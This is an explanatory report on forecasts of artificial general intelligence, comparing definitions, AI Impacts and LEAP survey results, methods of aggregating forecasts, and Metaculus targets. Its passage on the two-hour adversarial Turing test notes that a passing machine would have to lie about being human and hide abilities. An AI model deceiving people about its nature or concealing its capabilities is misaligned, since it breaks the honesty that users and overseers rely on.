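# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence in the early 2030s, and how organisations plan around them

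## What does a forecast of AGI in the early 2030s claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs most or all cognitive work tasks at least as well as people. Researchers were trying to predict when it would arrive before the term existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that in 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years away adult human-level machine intelligence was. Today's forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters, websites where anyone can enter a prediction, and models that extrapolate computing power or test results. Many of them give dates in the early 2030s, some give dates before 2030, and others give dates decades later.

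A date alone gives a reader little information. "AGI by 2032" might refer to a machine that outperforms the average office worker or one that outperforms the best living physicist. By then, the machine might be running only in one company's data centre, or it might already have replaced the staff of half the offices in a city. The forecaster might be nearly certain of the prediction or give it a 50% chance.

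### Five thresholds

The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), one of a series of surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, prefers the term top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" with the same meaning. The most detailed definition is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with outstanding forecasting records.

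| Definition | Work it covers | Whom the AI must match or beat | Cost and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI) | "most economically valuable work" | must outperform humans in general | "highly autonomous"; no cost limit |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | every task | must do better than human workers | unaided, and cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | every occupation | must do better than human workers | cheaper than human workers; enough that such machines "could be built" |
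| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | virtually all cognitive tasks | must at least equal top human experts | none |
| AGI, LEAP panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | commercially available, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour |

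Suppose that in 2032 a company sells a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at 95% of the desk work in every office occupation. It costs three times as much as the people it could replace, and it cannot lay bricks. The system is AGI by the LEAP definition but not by the AI Futures Project's, because the best lawyers and engineers still do better work. It does not meet the definition of HLMI, because it costs more than human workers and "every task" includes bricklaying, and it does not meet the definition of FAOL for the same reasons. Whether it meets OpenAI's definition depends on what counts as "most" valuable work, which the charter does not specify.

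Researchers in the 2023 survey gave dates for HLMI and FAOL that lie nearly seventy years apart, although the two should be almost equivalent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That does not match the survey's wording, which asked when machines could be built for any occupation. Employers might install them much later or never.

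Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13 also used the term HLMI, but for a much lower bar. It meant a machine able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". Unlike the AI Impacts definition, this covers most professions rather than every task, takes a typical human as the standard, and has no test of cost. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they should perhaps have said whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most people work in. Their respondents' median answer was 2040, and the AI Impacts figure a decade later was 2047. The second group was dating a harder achievement, so the later date doesn't show that experts had grown more cautious. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach the older wording to the AI Impacts results.

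Companies and forecasters have added other thresholds. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company's test, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, is intellectual ability at or above that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Headlines often report forecasts of this milestone as forecasts of AGI, which is a different claim. The AI Futures Project's own *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses "AGI" as a loose label for the whole set of milestones.

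None of these lines is very sharp. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan for it from below and rope themselves together before they reach it, but they will struggle to say at which step they walked in. Ord thinks it is already getting misty, and mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued existing frontier AI should count as AGI, though he would set the bar somewhat higher. The vagueness has practical effects. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

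### Existing, deployed, transformative

Two people who agree on the threshold may still be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. In the first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it, and outsiders may have no good way to confirm that it does. In the second, firms build the capability into widely used products and workflows. In the third, the effects become measurable in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

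HLMI, FAOL and TED-AI all concern the first stage, and AI Impacts told its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." The LEAP definition falls between the first and second stages, since the system must be on sale at a bounded cost. Strictly speaking, the LEAP panel forecasts when more than half of its members will agree that such a system exists. "Transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, concerns the third stage.

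Computer scientists typically forecast the first stage and economists the third. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both can be right. In 2030, a laboratory's system might pass every test of office work that anyone can devise. For two or three years it would be scarce, and the company would keep much of it for its own research. Banks, hospitals and ministries would start to buy it from 2033, then spend a decade rewriting their procedures and gradually reducing staff through retirement. National employment figures would look ordinary until about 2045. An employer who had read only one of the two forecasts would be badly prepared for this.

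A lag that long has a precedent in US manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. But software spreads faster than electric motors, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch, so Sarma and colleagues advise against assuming that the old lags will hold. Many people evidently still expect some lag. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Tetlock and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030, but US growth of 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the typical medium-run baseline.

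Which stage matters depends on who is planning. A security agency has to care about the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it. A labour ministry can watch for the third and will usually have more time to prepare.

### What a median date leaves out

Careful forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and leave some for "never". The median date is the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. Other quantiles work the same way, so the 25% date is the year by which they give it a 25% chance. The figures below are an invented example of a forecast made at the end of 2026.

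| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | Average chance per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 8% | 2.7% |
| 2034 | 25% | 3.4% |
| 2047 | 50% | 1.9% |
| 2075 | 75% | 0.9% |
| 2150 | 90% | 0.2% |

The median of this forecast, which is the date a newspaper would report, is 2047. But the forecaster gives AGI a one in four chance of arriving by the end of 2034, and the years from 2030 to 2034 have more probability per year than any other period in the table. The most likely single year, or mode, is more than a decade before the median. Lopsided forecasts like this are normal, because an event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive in the past but can always be delayed. For an organisation whose ten-year plan runs to the end of 2036, the chance that AGI arrives within the plan is about 29%, even according to a forecaster whom many people in the field would call a sceptic.

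A median in the early 2030s leaves an even chance that AGI comes later, perhaps much later. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom the press treats as a leading voice for early dates. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's likeliest year for TED-AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would have arrived by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, from the 10% date to the 90% date, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. His forecast put the chance of arrival at 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Ord thinks "four years" is a hopeless summary of such a forecast, since almost everyone would hear "between three and five". He adds that most people take a named year as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they take it as the median.

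Headlines also omit the conditions attached to forecasts. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption, which rules out a devastating war, for instance. The LEAP panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Removing a condition of this kind means multiplying each probability by the chance that AGI arrives. If the table above assumed that AGI arrives at some point, and the forecaster thought that 80% likely, the chance by the end of 2034 would be 0.8 × 25% = 20%, the chance by 2047 would be 40%, and the median would move back to about 2061.

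### Forecasts, scenarios and contingency plans

A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a given date. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future that people can use to test their plans, and it need not be considered likely. A contingency plan sets out what an organisation will do if a particular event occurs.

The probabilities in a forecast have to add up to 100%, so the outcomes must exclude one another. Scenarios can overlap, and the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* notes that the real future may borrow from each of its five contrasting scenarios, or begin as one and turn into another. People can make a contingency plan without fully agreeing on the odds. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare responses to events whose probability they still dispute.

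*AI 2027* is the standard example of a scenario mistaken for a forecast. Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland and others published this detailed story of very fast AI progress in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they faced a trade-off, because vague statements are more likely to come true, but working through events in detail is useful even when any one detailed version is improbable. Many reporters read the title as a prediction. When the group later published longer timelines, several newspapers compared the year it had previously considered most likely with a new median. Much of the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) addresses this error. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out and the end of 2030 the following January, so it did move later, but by less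 than a comparison with 2027 suggests.

### From mid-century towards the 2030s

Around 2020, central estimates for the arrival of AGI were commonly 2050 or later. According to Sarma and colleagues, surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved earlier since then, though by very different amounts. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their estimate from about 2070 to about 2033, for a target easier than many definitions of AGI, while the estimate from researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had moved only to 2047 by 2023. AI Impacts' report on its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, includes the phrase "sooner than we thought" in its headline.

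The meanings of "short timelines" and "long timelines" have changed along with the forecasts. Ord, citing an essay by Helen Toner, writes that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" expected AGI in ten to twenty years. Many who now defend "long timelines" expect human-level AI in about the same time.

Individual forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2050 at the start of 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It later moved back to the end of 2030, then became earlier again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the group's model, this milestone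 comes before TED-AI. A date in the early 2030s would have looked surprisingly early in 2020, but it is now later than these forecasters expect for automated research. It is still well over a decade earlier than the LEAP experts' median for AGI.

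## What do surveys of AI researchers and expert panels say?

AI Impacts ran its newest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. By then, at least one answer already looked far too late. The researchers' median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

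A 28-year error on mathematics would be a good reason to examine how researchers arrive at such dates, though it wouldn't show that their AGI forecasts are off by as much. The three earlier survey rounds make this possible in some detail. AI Impacts kept nearly all the questions the same from round to round, so the dates are comparable.

| Round | 50% date for HLMI (every task) | 50% date for FAOL (every occupation) |
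|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved in the six years to 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives two reasons to think that researchers had really changed their minds. The drop is far too large to be due to chance. The wider range of people invited in 2023 does not explain it either, because those who had published at the two conferences used in 2022 held much the same views as everyone else.

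Forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, changed much less. Both rounds asked about the same 32 tasks, and on average the dates moved only one year earlier. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Researchers in the later rounds also gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that all three surveys covered. Researchers expected most of these tasks to be less than ten years off, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, it is odd for the date for "everything" to jump by thirteen years when the dates for individual tasks barely change. The date for "everything" probably reflects a general impression of how fast the field is moving more than specific expectations about each task.

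### Who answers

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) took part. The 2022 survey had covered only NeurIPS and ICML.

Only 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey responded, and they may have been the ones with strong opinions about the future of AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025) addresses this concern. The organisation paid participants, typically $50 each, to give people without a special interest a reason to take part. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of people who answered one question went on to finish the survey. The response rate was also higher than the roughly 10% that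 an older analysis of 199 surveys predicts for a mailing of this size.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample. AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely than others to take part, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) considerably sooner than researchers educated in North America. Judging by this difference alone, a representative sample would have produced a slightly earlier date than 2047.

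None of these checks can account for who chooses to become an AI researcher. Sarma and colleagues note that people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to enter the field. If so, even a survey of every AI researcher would lean towards early dates. They also point out that nobody has a track record in predicting AGI, so there is no way to tell which researchers deserve more weight. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and they read the wide spread of answers as a sign that many of the individual predictions must be far off.

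Forecasts can depend a good deal on who is asked. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes people who had volunteered forecasts about AI in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Their median date was seventeen years earlier than that of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, which used the same definition of HLMI. Epoch AI characterises the volunteers as mostly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety.

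### Tasks and occupations

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different questions, and 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) while 774 gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL). The two groups' forecasts were 69 years apart, which is strange because the questions are nearly equivalent. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three rounds of the survey, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

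Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they list two differences in what respondents saw before giving their dates. Only those asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That should make the HLMI forecasts a little earlier, but it could explain 69 years only if respondents expected an extraordinary amount of disruption. The second difference looks like a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs, and the HLMI question didn't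 prompt respondents to look for the hardest task.

It is unclear which date better reflects what researchers believe. The HLMI group may have answered too quickly and overlooked jobs such as plumbing, or the FAOL group may have given too much weight to one difficult case.

AI Impacts also estimated the timeline a third way, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If someone joined ten years ago and thinks the area has covered a third of the distance since then, the remaining two thirds will take another twenty years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years implied by the HLMI answers and far from the 93 years implied by the FAOL answers. The method assumes that progress towards human level is steady and that researchers can judge the distance remaining, and each projection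 covers only one area of research, not all human work.

### Twenty years or forty

AI Impacts also asked the question in two forms. It gave half the respondents a probability and asked for a date ("fixed probabilities"), and gave the other half a number of years and asked for a probability ("fixed years"). Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), a reanalysis that AI Impacts published on its website, includes the raw 2023 answers for HLMI.

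| Question about HLMI | Median reply | Middle 70% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance reach 10%? | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| In how many years will the chance reach 50%? | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| In how many years will the chance reach 90%? | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 4% to 75% |
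| What is the chance within 40 years? | 50% | 10% to 95% |

People asked when the chance would reach 50% typically answered 20 years. People asked for the chance within 20 years typically answered 30%, and their median reply reached 50% only at 40 years. If respondents had a settled belief, the second group would typically have answered 50% for 20 years. The group asked for dates reached a 10% chance after 5 years, and the group asked for probabilities reached it after 10. Asking for a probability instead of a date therefore doubled the forecast time at both points where the table allows a direct comparison.

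AI Impacts assigned the two forms at random among hundreds of people, so the groups are very unlikely to have held different views on AI, and the difference must come from the form of the question. It also appears for particular jobs, such as retail sales. People given the fixed-years form typically gave a 50% chance by 2043 for that job, while about 85% of those given the other form put their 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

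The published HLMI date of 2047 combines the answers of both groups. Grace and colleagues calculate that the fixed-probabilities answers alone put the 50% point in 2040, 17 years away, and the fixed-years answers alone put it in 2057, 34 years away. The trend towards shorter forecasts from 2022 to 2023 holds despite this gap. Even the fixed-years group's 34-year wait in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years the two groups combined gave in 2022.

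The two forms of the question produced very different answers for full automation of labour (FAOL). Respondents asked when it would reach a 50% chance typically answered 70 years. Those asked for the chance within 50 years typically answered 10%, and their median answer for 10 years was zero.

Adamczewski mentions in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable, rather than say that experts disagree. Most researchers have presumably never needed a date for the automation of all human work, so they come up with one on the spot when surveyed, and the numbers in the question influence their answer.

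### From three numbers to a curve

Each respondent supplied only three points, for example 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. To combine thousands of such answers and estimate probabilities for years that nobody was asked about, an analyst has to turn each set of points into a full curve of the probability of arrival by every future year, then merge the curves into one.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard lopsided curve for waiting times, to each person's answers. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can generally pass through two points but not three, and the resulting compromise is sometimes a poor fit. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined result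 hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The merging step matters more. Averaging everyone's dates fails because a few people gave gigantic numbers. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was about 784,000, while the median was 70. The AI Impacts analyses instead average the probabilities that each person's curve assigns to a given year, and repeat this for each year.

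Using the median probability instead would be just as easy. An invented group of five forecasters shows how the results differ.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2035 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 31% | 10% |
| Chance by 2100 | 20% | 80% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 79% | 95% |

The enthusiasts D and E raise the mean for 2035, and the sceptic A lowers it for 2100. Averaging therefore produces a flatter curve, with more probability on both early and very late dates. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he checked.

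Another way to combine forecasts is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely drops, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds drops to 1.0%. This is useful if the second forecaster has good grounds for the lower number, but a mistake if they are overconfident. The method fails on this survey's untrimmed data because many respondents' curves reach exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such value determines the whole result, so Adamczewski had to trim the extremes first. He found that the ordinary average gives about the same result as treating every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. That much trimming seems drastic, since AI Impacts had asked people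 for their 10% and 90% dates.

His own version uses the median and merges the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving the two equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

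The FAOL median in this table is six years earlier than the published 2116. This difference matters little compared with the effect of averaging on the 80% date. Averaging pushed that date out to the 29th century because a sizeable minority of respondents gave FAOL little chance of ever happening.

Adamczewski combined the forecasts for tasks and occupations into one because he expected that people would end up citing a single number anyway, and that readers given two would pick the one they liked. He looked at twenty academic works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He would prefer people to say that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103.

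The median from combining the two questions is a fairer one-line summary than "experts say 2047". But if half the respondents answer one question and half answer the other, with results seventy years apart, few people in either group may agree with the combined date. When Adamczewski plotted the chances that people gave to full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100, he found one cluster near zero and another near certainty. He has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is much more confident that analysts should show the range of opinion. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

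### The early 2030s in the researchers' answers

On the published curve, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047. Reading between those points puts the 25% date at about 2033, so they gave HLMI a 20–25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s. A newspaper could have reported that figure as accurately as it reported the 2047 date.

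That figure depends on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked the fixed-years group almost exactly this question, the chance of HLMI within ten years (by 2033). The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. The FAOL answers are lower still, since the combined FAOL curve doesn't reach 10% until 2037. The same population of researchers therefore put the chance of machines that can do all human work by the early 2030s at anywhere from a few per cent to about 25%.

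An organisation with a ten-year plan will usually want to know how likely AGI is before the plan ends. This is a fixed-years question, which draws more cautious answers than asking when AGI will arrive, as a journalist might. Neither form is known to be more accurate, so a planner who uses the lower figure because it matches the planning question should remember that the other wording would have produced a forecast of AGI arriving in half the time.

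### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute sends new questions to the same Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) each month, rather than surveying a whole profession every year or so. This lets it track whether individual panellists change their minds. The panel includes experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on short-range questions. Panellists also explain their answers, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first main report, draws on 1.7 million words of these explanations.

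The institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Anyone who wants to use these dates in a plan has to put the other 20% back in.

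| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance (multiplied by 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the experts' overall probability of AGI passes 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. The probability of AGI by the early 2030s must be lower than the 20% for 2039, perhaps much lower.

Multiplying the two medians gives only an approximate answer, because different people may give the median answer to each question. In a panel of three, for example, one member might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The second might say 80% and 10%, and the third 95% and 60%. The median answers, 80% and 25%, multiply to 20%, but the members' own overall chances of AGI by 2039 are 12.5%, 8% and 57%, so the true median is 12.5%. The error disappears if the members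 who most doubt that AGI will arrive also give the latest dates for it, since the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. That seems a reasonable guess about most panels, so 20% by 2039 is probably not far off.

The LEAP median of 2050 is close to the AI Impacts figure of 2047 partly by coincidence. LEAP's AGI is an easier target than HLMI, with looser conditions on scope and cost, and the LEAP experts answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. Both differences should make their date earlier, but it is three years later. Perhaps a panel that includes economists and policy specialists is more cautious than a group of machine-learning researchers, or perhaps the AI Impacts respondents would have given later dates if their question had included as many explicit conditions as LEAP's. The FAOL result suggests that people give later dates when a question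 makes them think about details.

Opinions differ widely even within the panel. Across all its questions, the institute's 2025 report attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. An organisation that hires one adviser from this panel therefore gets an uncertain forecast that another adviser might not share. When asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040, the median expert said 60%. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the likelihood at around 81% and another quarter at 30%.

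The 2025 report also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. Since then, the panel has come to expect larger effects from AI. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth wave, the institute asked how AI would rank in 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

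By spring 2026, the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI in 2040 would rank at level 9 or 10. This is well above the chance of about 20% that they gave to AGI by 2039, partly because the 35% is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. Many experts may also think that AI could change the world as much as farming did without ever meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

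The superforecasters were initially more cautious than the experts, but most of that difference has disappeared, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median forecast for AGI is three years earlier than the experts', and they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

### Predicting what the panel will say

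LEAP's AGI dates are, strictly, forecasts of when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Without some kind of vote, the question might never have a clear answer, because nobody is going to test a machine against the best tenth of professionals in every office occupation.

The drawback is that the dates refer to a change in expert opinion. A majority of the panel might recognise a suitable system a year or two after it goes on sale, or much later if they raise their standards as the machines improve. The definition of AGI is also slightly unclear. The institute's article defines it by comparison with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panellists who had the footnote's version in mind would have been predicting the date of a harder achievement.

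An earlier LEAP question about the panel's future opinion caused confusion. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project, stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

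The institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario was the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert thought that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid". In an election, a forecast that a candidate will get 23% of the vote is very different from a forecast that she has a 23% chance of winning. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid, because people disagree about how to describe the same events.

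In November 2025, Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticised the framing of the question, and readers argued in the online discussion that the answers could not be converted into probabilities. The institute accepted the point within about a week and rewrote the passage in its report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists. But the launch announcement had already used the original version, and "experts see a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030" is the sort of claim people copy into briefings.

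The 2026 AGI question doesn't have this fault. Either more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists or they won't, so the 80% is a probability. But it is the probability of a verdict by the panel, and an employer who wants to know when such a system could first be on the market should allow for it arriving before the experts agree that it is AGI.

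## What do forecasting platforms and prediction markets say?

By early December 2026, about 1,900 people had answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast. Their median forecast was 15 April 2030, twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' median for AGI. The dates differ partly because the two groups are made up of different people and partly because Metaculus defines "general AI" differently.

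Each Metaculus participant enters a probability curve over future years. The site averages everyone's latest curves, giving newer ones more weight, and publishes the median of the result. Its long-standing formula numbers the curves from oldest to newest and gives curve number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With 1,900 curves, the newest 200 have about 90% of the weight. The median can therefore respond quickly to news, but it mostly reflects the views of a couple of hundred people who updated recently.

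### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus has two AGI questions, and both require a single system to pass four tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) set the easier target in January 2020, and the "general AI" question followed in August.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
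| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions |
| Problem solving | Match a 75th-percentile student on the SAT mathematics exam, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only first answers |
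| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, using a robot body and written instructions |

The exam questions and programming problems are the easiest items for today's models. The Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which, is much harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest item on the weak list because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to make the machine fail. Traders commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* discussed a five-minute version in which participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A two-hour test with expert judges would be much harder. The machine would also have to lie about being human and hide anything it does too well, and one commenter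 doubted that any company would train an AI to deceive people to that extent.

The robotics item requires only one successful demonstration. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, reproduces the Metaculus rules in full in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Under these rules, the question can resolve through a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The official date is the day the developers first publicly described the system, even if it is only later judged to qualify.

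80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers advice organisation, calls this definition both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so an AI could do remote office jobs and still fail to build the Ferrari. But none of the four tests requires the AI to work on a long project or have an original scientific idea, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

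The Metaculus target is clearly easier than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys, because it includes only one physical task and sets no limit on cost. LEAP's definition is probably harder than the Metaculus target overall, because it requires far more ability in office work. But LEAP leaves out physical work, so the Metaculus target could turn out to be harder if robotics progresses slowly enough.

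### From 2070 to 2030

In 2020, Metaculus participants expected general AI in about 2070. By the end of October 2022 their median forecast was 2040, and it has since moved both earlier and later. The table shows forecasts from copies of the Metaculus question pages. The "middle half" runs from the 25% date to the 75% date.

| Reading | General AI, median | General AI, middle half | Weakly general AI, median |
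|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | December 2026 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | October 2027 |
| Spring 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | June 2028 |
| July–October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | September 2027 |

The median forecast in December 2026 is April 2030, the same as in February 2025. In between, forecasters moved the date three years later and then moved it back to April 2030. An organisation that had revised its plans after each reading would have ended up planning for the original date, but with an expected wait of less than three and a half years instead of just over five.

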